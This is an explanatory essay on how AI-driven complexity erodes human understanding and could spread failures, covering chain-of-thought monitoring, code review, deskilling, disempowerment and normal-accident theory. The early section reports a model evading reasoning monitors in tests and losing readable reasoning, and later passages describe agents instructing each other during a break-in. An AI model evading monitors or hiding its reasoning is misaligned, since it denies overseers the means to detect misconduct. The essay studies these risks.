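People can't act on a warning they can't interpret, and in the hospital example quite possibly nobody would have connected the extra deaths with an update. People who worry about complexity expect such situations to become common. They fear that developers will train models they can't explain, programmers will approve code they haven't read, and professionals will lose skills they no longer practise. Governments and markets might then keep running for years with few people able to understand or influence them.

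People can often depend safely on a system they don't understand, as long as somebody still understands it well enough to repair a failure in time. A surgeon, for example, doesn't need to know how the hospital's boiler works if somebody else does. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programming teams, where a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem only if no colleague can fill it.

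### What developers know about a trained model

Developers can read every parameter of their model and record every number it computes, but they can't easily tell what the numbers mean. An ordinary program contains instructions such as "if the account is overdrawn, refuse the payment", which one programmer wrote and another can check. No single parameter of a language model stands for a rule like that. To find out what the model will do with a given input, developers generally have to run it. They can't run it on every possible input, so their tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

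Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model mean. They look for patterns that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in one of its models that became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. The inside of a model can therefore be partly understood, but it is much easier to find a pattern for a bridge than to show that no pattern anywhere in the model would lead it to sabotage a power station.

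An easier method is to read what the model writes while it works. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other software to scan these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The method works only if the important steps appear in the text. It became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing to selected customers in September 2026. The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning compared with earlier models.

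OpenAI's other findings are more reassuring. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra could evade the monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to do so. The company found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited largely to tasks that need little reasoning. In alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But a model can behave better and still be harder to check, and its good record is then slightly weaker evidence because its written reasoning was one of the ways to discover misconduct.

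Some of this loss may come from a design choice. An ordinary language model passes its internal numbers through a stack of layers once for each piece of text it writes. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes those numbers through some of the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the design and extend it until nobody could read any of the model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Nobody knows how to train a capable model whose parameters are easy to read, but a company can choose to give up some efficiency to keep the written reasoning useful.

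### Code that works and code that people understand

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change takes effect. Reviewers catch mistakes and also learn how the rest of the program works. AI can now write changes much faster than colleagues can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at one company before and after management told them to double their output with AI, a demand known as the "2x mandate". The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The remaining human reviewers stayed careful. After the mandate they wrote about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written changes than on others, and these changes took about 20 per cent longer to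 get from the first human review to acceptance. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically after AI review.

The code showed little sign of getting worse. AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41, but the company accepted them at the same rate. The number of changes that each developer later undid rose by a factor of 1.4, while the number of all changes rose by a factor of 1.8, so developers undid a smaller share. This counts against the complexity concern, at least in its more pessimistic forms. But an undone change shows only that somebody noticed a fault. A company could undo a smaller share of its changes every month while fewer of its employees could explain how its software works.

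*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of changes showed traceable signs of AI. The true share is probably higher, since programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, and a laboratory's private code may differ from what it publishes. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the other changes throughout the period, but the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a small number of very active contributors caused it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, called "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Reviewers also wrote only about half as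 many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, whether or not the change showed signs of AI. People are therefore paying less attention to code across these projects generally, and unreviewed changes are most common where automation is heaviest.

Writers have several names for this lack of understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues define *cognitive debt* as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what their work requires them to understand. *Comprehension debt* often means the same gap in one person, though *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) also applies it to teams. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) uses the title term for the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain. All three are called debts because a team that saves time now may have to spend more later, when the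 program fails or needs changing.

Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 sources in which programmers discuss the problem, mostly articles by individual practitioners. They typically complain that nobody notices the debt while the program works and passes its tests. When something breaks, a fault that once took ten minutes to fix can take four hours, because the team first has to work out how its own software behaves. Some programmers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. Others describe anxiety, or feel that they have turned from craftsmen into factory managers. The programmers recommend small changes that a person can review in one sitting, written reasons for each decision, and a rule that nobody may submit code they can't explain. One suggestion is to have an AI agent quiz the programmer and block the change until the answers are good enough.

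These accounts explain how cognitive debt might arise, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. A search for articles about lost understanding will mainly turn up people who are worried about it, and Tavantzis and colleagues give no frequencies for similar reasons. Many of the accounts also respond to one February 2026 blog post by Margaret-Anne Storey, a co-author of the study. The team excluded sources that merely repeated her argument, but she influenced how the remaining writers describe their experience.

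Ginac describes two ways the debt can grow. A newcomer who gives every problem to a model never forms a picture of the system, while an experienced engineer has an accurate picture that gradually goes out of date. In one of his examples, an engineer designed the check that stops a payment service from charging customers twice. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes, all of which pass their tests. One of them moves the step that creates a payment's identifying key, so every repeated attempt now looks like a new payment. When customers complain of double charges, she relies on her old picture of the system and looks first at her check, which is working correctly.

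If this happens often, approval by a senior engineer is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because reading a change does not give the engineer the same understanding as working it out. Ginac suggests a way to test whether it does. If so, organisations that rely heavily on AI should take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, but no longer to notice them. Nobody has yet run such a study.

His only real-world example is inconclusive, as he admits. Press reports blamed AI tools for disruptions at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026. Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls had caused the December disruption and that AI-written code had caused none of the March incidents. It acknowledged that in one of those incidents an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal page. The public record doesn't show how well the engineers understood the systems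 that failed.

### Asking the AI to explain itself

If AI writes more code than people can follow, it might also explain that code to them. Developers already use it this way. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it. A good explanation can point a reviewer to the lines that matter or give a newcomer an overview in minutes. A programmer can test the explanation by using it to predict how the program will handle an unusual input, then running the program. In the same survey, 89 per cent said they checked whether AI-written review comments were valid.

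This works best for questions about what the code does. It is less reliable for questions about why the code is written as it is, because a model asked for its reasons generates plausible text, as it does for any other request. One programmer in the collection by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that AI may invent a confident reason, which is worse than admitting ignorance. If the code reflects a misreading of the task, the model's explanation may repeat the mistake, and the reviewer will then learn it too.

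Checking explanations also takes time, which the reviewers already lacked. *Level Up!* found no support for the idea that AI review removes the extra workload that AI-written code creates. The people who most need an explanation are also the least able to judge it. Mahmoud cites a study in which students valued ChatGPT's explanations but recognised that they needed some background knowledge to assess them. AI explanations can therefore slow the loss of understanding if enough people can still tell when an explanation is wrong.

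### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best-known study of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the work of Budzyń and colleagues, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced such software into routine practice. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

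| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The result is worrying because adenomas matter to patients and the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the patients who came after the change may have differed from those who came before, and detection may vary with the season. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marker and become less watchful without it, in which case a reminder might restore their performance. Ginac proposes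 this test for programmers. If someone does well again when told to check carefully, the problem was attention rather than missing knowledge.

It is also somewhat uncertain how much the software helps. Randomised trials found that doctors detect more adenomas while it is running. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this, and that evidence on whether doctors get better or worse over time is still scarce.

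Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without AI assistance. According to Ginac's summary, AI assistance impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Another controlled experiment with programmers, described by Tavantzis and colleagues, found that those who let AI steer their work could complete the tasks but were significantly less able to explain what they had done or apply it elsewhere. Both experiments studied people learning something new, so they can't show that experts who use AI for years will forget what they know.

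Failure to learn may be the greater danger in the long run, since today's beginners are supposed to become the experts who supervise AI later. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed a similar problem in automated plants, which depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. She noted that nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills. Those operators were still there to teach their successors. Ginac argues that AI may remove this period of overlap, because experienced programmers stop working out changes for themselves at the same time as newcomers do.

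### Using AI heavily without losing understanding

A person can use AI every day and learn more from it by asking for criticism of their own attempts or for harder exercises. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found signs that outcomes differ between users, based on 10,419 people who used Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, between 2018 and 2025. For most users, practice that looked more like AI use was associated with slower growth in skill. Users who had reached the teams for two elite competitions showed no such slowdown. Among those who started in the AI era and qualified for one of these competitions, a larger shift towards this kind of practice was associated with better performance when AI was not allowed.

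These are correlations, and most people who let AI do their practice for them don't qualify for an elite team. The result still refutes the claim that heavy use must reduce skill. It also shows that skill is hard to judge from finished work. Two programmers can hand in equally good AI-assisted work when only one of them could have done it alone, and their employer won't know which one until the AI is unavailable or wrong.

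Research on education is similarly mixed. Mahmoud reports a meta-analysis of science and technology teaching in which AI had a positive effect on average, but individual results varied enormously. The average effect disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Design seems to matter a great deal. Students must do much more of the work themselves with tutoring software that only gives hints than with a chatbot that writes the whole program. Prior knowledge also matters. In one study Mahmoud cites, stronger beginners ignored bad suggestions, while struggling students followed them and gained a false sense of competence.

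People can therefore choose to use AI in ways that preserve their understanding, but these are usually slower. A programmer with a deadline has an immediate reason to accept code that works, while the benefits of studying it come later.

### Why calm periods could make a crisis worse

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, turns this conflict between present output and later understanding into a mathematical model of an economy. Each person has a stock of *cognitive capital*, *k*, which is their ability to reason and check things without AI. They also have a stock of *cognitive debt*, *b*, made up of work they produced with AI but couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone. In each period they choose what share of their demanding work to hand to AI, *a*, and how much deliberate practice to do, *x*. The two stocks then change as follows:

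*k* (next period) = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

*b* (next period) = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − ρ*x*

In the first equation, a person loses a fraction δ of their skill in each period. They gain skill by working without AI, through the function ℓ, and by practicing, at the rate ν. In the second equation, existing debt grows at the rate *r*, because someone who has missed the basics finds the next thing harder to learn. Handing work to AI adds debt through the function *d*, which rises more and more steeply, and practice reduces debt at the rate ρ.

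Meng's simulation sets δ at 4 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a firm's staff start with 100 units of skill and 10 of debt, then gain 3 units of skill from unaided work and take on 2 units of new debt. After one period they have 99 units of skill (100 − 4 + 3) and 13 of debt (10 + 1 + 2). The ratio of debt to skill, which Meng calls leverage, has risen from 0.10 to 0.13.

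Nobody sees this happen, because in normal times output is skill multiplied by a boost from AI, and debt has no effect on it. In a crisis, such as an outage or a task beyond the AI's abilities, the boost shrinks and debt reduces output directly. The reduction is larger in a severe crisis than in a mild one.

People in the model judge the risk of a crisis from how often crises have happened. After each calm period, they multiply their estimate by 1 − λ, where λ is the weight they give to the latest experience. If they start at 30 per cent and λ is 0.1, their estimate falls to about 10 per cent after ten calm periods and below 4 per cent after twenty. As they grow more confident, they hand more work to AI, which increases leverage and therefore the true risk of a crisis. Eventually the true risk exceeds their estimate. The economist Hyman Minsky gave a similar account of finance, in which years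 without a crash encourage the borrowing that makes the next crash worse.

A crisis may not end the process. If competition forces people to restore their output at once, they may use more AI because rebuilding their skills would take too long. Leverage then continues to rise, and the next crisis is at least as bad. Meng calls this a false-correction loop.

Much of this follows directly from what Meng assumes:

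- True risk rises with leverage because the model defines it that way.
- Debt compounds faster than skill fades, and at high levels of AI use the learning that people get from unaided work can't make up the difference.
- People learn about risk only from past crises. Meng's introduction describes this as rational updating, but the model section concedes that people who understood how debt builds up would not necessarily relax in calm times.
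- The proof that leverage rises leaves out the practice terms, ν*x* and ρ*x*, so it applies only when nobody practises.

The last assumption makes a large difference. If practice in the example above adds 2 units of skill and removes 4 of debt, the staff end the period with 101 units of skill and 9 of debt, and leverage falls to 0.09. The model therefore supports the unaided examinations and regular drills that Meng recommends, but it can't show that people will neglect them. Airlines and hospitals also learn from near misses, so their sense of danger need not fade with every year without a disaster.

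None of the model's quantities comes from data. Meng starts from a field experiment in which analysts at the Boston Consulting Group did worse with AI on problems beyond its abilities. This shows that people trusted AI too much during the task, not that they had lost skill over time. The model also predicts that the most skilled people will use AI most and may eventually fall behind those who began with less skill. This fits poorly with the evidence from Codeforces and the classroom studies, where learning suffered mostly among weaker users. Meng acknowledges that the prediction depends on AI helping skilled people most, and that it is not yet known whether the trade-off is large in reality.

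### Tools that people have never understood

One objection is that society has managed other things people didn't understand, so it can manage AI too. Most drivers can't repair an engine, and programmers have always copied code they didn't fully understand, as Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.

Engines don't support the objection much, because mechanics and engineers understand them. Aspirin is a better example. Doctors could use it safely without knowing how it worked because the drug stayed the same from year to year, so experience with past patients was a good guide to the next one. A company can replace an AI model overnight and give the new one tasks that nobody has tested it on, so long experience with the old model is a less reliable guide to the new one.

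The calculator is another common comparison. People feared that it would ruin arithmetic, and many of us are worse at long division than our grandparents were, with no terrible results. Ginac replies that a calculator carries out a calculation that a person has chosen, while a language model also chooses the method. People who can no longer do long division still know when to divide, but someone who has never worked out how a payment system should behave may not recognise a wrong answer.

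The objection does refute the view that people must understand every tool they use. A society can rely on something it doesn't understand if that thing changes slowly, fails in familiar ways and has a substitute. This is true of some uses of AI, such as a program that suggests films, but much less true of an agent that rewrites a bank's software.

### When institutions no longer need people

Understanding gives people little protection if they lack the power to act on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. One is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that they have always needed human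 work and thought to function. If AI supplies both more cheaply, that need disappears and people's ability to steer these systems weakens.

About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, workers receive less money and have less say in what the economy produces. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to competitors that don't. In a mild version of this scenario, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources. It would be worse if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

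*Culture.* Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such an idea circulating. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training text for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same character in models from other companies.

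Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often give them less of a voice. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated security forces and tax revenue from AI companies would not depend on its citizens for money or on soldiers and police to carry out its orders.

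Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would reliably correct another. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies would also have the money and motive to influence the laws meant to restrain them. In the researchers' account, this could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. The same process could make government harder to understand. If AI drafts the laws and also advises the officials who review them, citizens may need more AI to find out what their government is doing.

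The argument is more convincing as a warning about incentives than as a prediction, because the prediction requires AI to replace people in nearly all important work, and the employment figures of 2026 show nothing close to that. States also face restraints other than incentives. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both examples come from states that still need most of their citizens, and that nobody has observed a state that didn't.

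They do suggest ways to detect the process early, such as tracking the share of national income that goes to labour and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. If AI became far more capable over a decade and these figures barely moved, the argument would look much weaker. A steady shift towards AI in both would support it, even if people were getting richer and had no complaints.

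## How failures in connected systems could spread and add up

People who lose their understanding of a system, or their say in how it runs, may not be harmed until something fails. The harm then depends largely on whether the failure spreads. If only a hospital's scheduling software stops working, the hospital has a difficult day. But if the same fault also stops the pharmacy, the ambulance service and the company that could repair them, the whole region has an emergency. People who share the complexity concern fear that AI will cause more local failures to spread in this way. A few argue that many such harms together could end in a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

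### Accidents without a single cause

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also believed, from another instrument's reading, that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. None of these faults was remarkable by itself, and the operators' mistake was understandable given what they could see.

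Afterwards the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will keep having accidents like this one however carefully people run them. He called them *normal accidents*, and traced them to two properties in combination:

- *Interactive complexity.* Parts of the system affect each other in ways that lie outside the normal sequence of work. *When Accidents Are Normal*, an essay on Perrow, quotes his definition, which includes interactions that the designers intended as well as those they didn't.
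- *Tight coupling.* There is no slack between the parts to slow a failure down.

He sorted industries and organisations by these properties. The table gives a typical example of each combination.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can pause a flood, but engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but there is usually a week to fix a timetable problem. In a nuclear power station, people may be unable to foresee an interaction and have no time to work it out once it begins. They may even make matters worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island, because at first they don't know what the problem is.

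AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), an entry on a US government website about patient safety, describes Perrow's theory of normal accidents as pessimistic. According to the entry, a major accident in some settings becomes more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety. But an accident that is almost certain eventually can still be unlikely during a system's working life. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year will almost certainly have one if it runs for ever, yet the chance over 40 years is only about 0.4 per cent. Perrow's theory identifies systems in which such accidents can happen but doesn't give their frequency, so it cannot by itself predict an AI disaster.

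Perrow also thought that safeguards can cause accidents. Princeton University Press's description of his book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. Suppose a hospital has one AI agent move patient records to a new database and a second AI system watch it for suspicious behaviour. If the second system wrongly stops the transfer halfway, neither database is complete, and doctors may not know which one to trust. Most safeguards prevent far more failures than they cause, but designers still have to count the failures they add.

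Perrow's theory is narrower than people who apply it to AI sometimes assume. *Book Review*, a review of his book, points out that he was interested in technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple far more lives. He left out harm that is diffuse and happens by design, such as pollution from burning coal. Mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to AI would also come from systems working as intended. The theory could help explain an AI-related blackout, but it does little to explain slow harms like these.

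### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Many AI systems act only through software, and the best-documented accident of that type happened in the US financial markets. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that oversee futures and share trading. The agencies themselves took no official position on its conclusions. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

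Investors were already nervous that day about European debt. The crash began in the market for E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies:

- *2:32 pm.* A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, and took no account of price or time.
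- *2:41 pm.* High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had probably bought many of the first contracts. They now sold about 2,000 of them quickly. Their trading increased the total volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
- *2:45:13 pm.* With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to what they held. The price dropped 1.7 per cent in about the same time.
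- *2:45:28 pm.* The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-Minis trade, automatically paused the market for five seconds.

The fund had sold on this scale before, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, but on 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The program did exactly what its users had asked. But it used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, and volume was misleading that day because computers were selling the same contracts to each other.

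On 6 May the fall also spread from futures to shares, through a kind of trading that is normally useful because it keeps the two markets in line. Firms that profit from small price differences between markets bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the equivalent shares, which pushed share prices down. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities added another possible cause when they accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of distorting the market with large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

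The five-second pause stopped the fall in E-Minis. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second had triggered the pause. Buyers returned during it, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold more than half of its total while the price was rising. The fund's order was therefore not enough to keep the crash going without the reactions of other programs, which the pause had interrupted.

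Other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop whenever prices moved too sharply, so that staff could find out what was happening. This is sensible for one firm, but on 6 May a great many stopped at almost the same moment, leaving some shares with no serious buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. The CME's pause had stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' pauses removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. This fits Perrow's warning about safeguards quite closely.

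By about 3 pm most prices had returned to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The Flash Crash is evidence that programs can produce an unintended cascade within minutes, even when no part is broken, and that a simple interruption can end one. Many services can't reverse errors the way an exchange can cancel trades, as when a hospital gives a patient the wrong dose of medicine.

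### How a small change can make cascades much larger

A simple calculation helps to show why connections matter so much. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose that each failure causes *R* further failures on average. (Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people each patient infects.) One initial failure then causes *R* others, those cause *R*² more between them, and so on. The expected total *T*, including the initial failure, is

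*T* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Multiplying the sum by *R* gives the same sum without its first term, so *RT* = *T* − 1. If *R* is below 1, then *T* = 1/(1 − *R*).

| *R* | Expected total number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No such bound |

When *R* is 1 or more, each round of failures is on average at least as large as the one before. The cascade then ends only if it dies out by chance, someone intervenes, or nothing is left to fail.

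Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight failures to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to just 0.99 adds ninety. A society could therefore connect its systems more closely for years and see only slightly larger accidents, until one more small change made them far larger. *R* can rise without any individual part becoming less reliable. If a service is connected to 20 others and has a 2.5 per cent chance of bringing down each of them when it fails, *R* is 0.5. Connecting it to 40 others, with the same chance for each, raises *R* to 1.

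Individual cascades can also differ widely from the average. If each failure causes two others 45 per cent of the time and none otherwise, *R* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10, but more than half of all initial failures spread no further. If the chance of causing two others rises to 60 per cent, *R* is 1.2. One initial failure in three would then start a cascade that grows without limit, but the rest would still die out by themselves.

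This affects how reassuring it is that most accidents stay local. Even with *R* at 1.2, five accidents in a row would all die out about 13 per cent of the time. Ten in a row would do so less than 2 per cent of the time, so a long record of contained accidents is good evidence that *R* was below 1 for the systems that produced it. *R* may have changed if companies have since connected those systems to one another or replaced their staff with agents.

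In real cascades, unlike in this calculation, *R* can change. It can rise, as when one power line fails and the others have to carry its load, or fall as people notice and start to disconnect systems. The calculation also counts every failure equally, although a broken website matters much less than a broken water supply.

### What AI could do to the spread of failures

If thousands of organisations use the same AI model, a bad update can make them all fail together. This raises the number of initial failures without changing *R*. If an update breaks 50 hospitals at once and *R* is 0.9, the expected total is 500 failures, instead of the 10 expected from a single initial failure. But sharing a model can also raise *R*. Organisations often catch each other's errors, as when a pharmacist questions a doctor's prescription. If the doctor and the pharmacist rely on the same model, it may well make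 the same mistake for both, and the error goes through.

Speed raises *R* because people have less time to intervene. In the Flash Crash, the worst of the fall in futures took about 15 seconds, too little time for people to meet and decide on a response. AI agents working through ordinary office software are much slower than high-frequency traders, but they can still complete hundreds of steps before a manager reads a report about the first.

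Agents can also act on each other's output. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways this could make a small error grow. In an *error cascade*, other systems build on one system's mistake. In a *feedback loop*, the mistake comes back to the system that made it. The fund's program was caught in such a loop when its own selling helped create the trading volume that made it sell faster. Language models can interact in far more varied ways, because one agent can send another almost any instruction in plain words, as OpenAI's agents did during the July break-in at Hugging Face.

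Other choices lower *R*. Restricting an agent's access limits how far its mistakes can spread. A supplier can release an update to a few customers before the rest. Its customers can keep a stock of medicine or cash for when an automated service stops, or retain staff who can do the work by hand. Regulators can set up pauses that stop everyone at once. AI itself might also help, because finding a fault in seconds gives it less time to spread.

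Some of these measures conflict. Hospitals that buy from several AI suppliers are less likely to fail together, but their systems must exchange data in more ways, which creates new interactions. Large stocks and spare staff are expensive, and firms often buy AI to do without them. Whether *R* rises or falls therefore depends largely on how companies deploy AI, and a more capable model could raise or lower it.

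Not every danger from AI involves a cascade. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the deliberate use of AI to make a biological weapon as a linear risk, because a malicious person gets help from a capable model and then releases the weapon. The usual remedies for misuse, such as screening customers and testing a model's capabilities, suit that case better than studying how systems are connected. Chin puts risks that arise from feedback and unforeseen interactions in a separate category and recommends analyzing them with other methods.

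### Organisations that run hazardous systems safely

Aircraft carriers have few serious accidents, even though their crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, at sea and at night, a few steps from fuel and bombs. Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to fail would lead us to expect frequent disasters there. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations to learn how they avoid such accidents, and called them *high-reliability organisations*.

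The researchers found some common habits. Staff treat a near miss as a warning, not as proof that the system works. They train constantly and have several people check the same thing. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem takes over, regardless of rank. Even a junior sailor may stop a landing after seeing a danger on the deck.

This is evidence against the view that accidents depend only on how a system is built, but it is less clear how much of it applies to AI. A carrier has one commander, a generous budget, equipment that changes slowly and no commercial competitors. AI systems are spread across thousands of firms with no common authority, and a supplier can change the model overnight. An individual hospital or laboratory could copy the carrier's habits, but it is much less clear who would practise them for the connections between organisations, where a cascade would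 spread.

Air traffic control may also support Perrow's side of the argument. He thought that many production processes had started out complex and tightly coupled but became less so through experience and better design. The same seemed to him to have happened in air traffic control, through better organisation and technical fixes. If he was right, controllers work safely partly because people rebuilt the system so that a mistake leaves time to react. That would be encouraging for AI, but it would also mean that careful staff are not enough.

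*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety that draws heavily on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, criticises both schools. It argues that Perrow recognised the difficulties but was "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. It describes an alternative that treats safety as a property of the whole system, which engineers can analyse and design for.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply an approach of this type to AI. Engineers first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. The diagram has four main parts. Take an AI system that assigns hospital beds:

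- the *controller* is the AI, including its picture of which beds are free;
- the *actuators* carry out its decisions, here by sending messages to the wards;
- the *controlled process* is the movement of patients;
- the *sensors* report back, here through the hospital's records.

Suppose nurses update the records every hour, which was often enough when a person assigned the beds. The AI reassigns beds every minute using those records, so it sends new patients to beds that are already full. The model, the nurses and the records are all working as intended, so checking each part separately would find nothing wrong. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can create a hazard while working exactly as its developers trained it to. They count this as a loss of control, even though no machine has resisted anyone.

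The method could expose many problems before they harm a hospital or a bank. However, Barrett and colleagues have so far worked it out only for a simple arrangement with one controller. They have not yet fully dealt with groups of agents, AI that improves itself, or systems with nobody in charge, which are the arrangements that would worry Perrow most. They also leave open whether the method would work for an AI as capable as a person, and say there can be no evidence about this at present.

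### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that many lesser harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe. Under this *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts it with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

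Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of small AI harms to climate change. No single car journey alters the climate, but greenhouse gases build up until the damage is serious and perhaps irreversible. A convincing fake video or a stolen identity is not an existential threat on its own, and most people would call it an ethical or social problem. Kasirzadeh thinks experts are wrong to treat such problems as separate from extinction, because small harms could together lead to it.

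She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which AI runs cities, homes and much of the economy. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its threats:

| Threat | What has happened by 2040 |
|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible |
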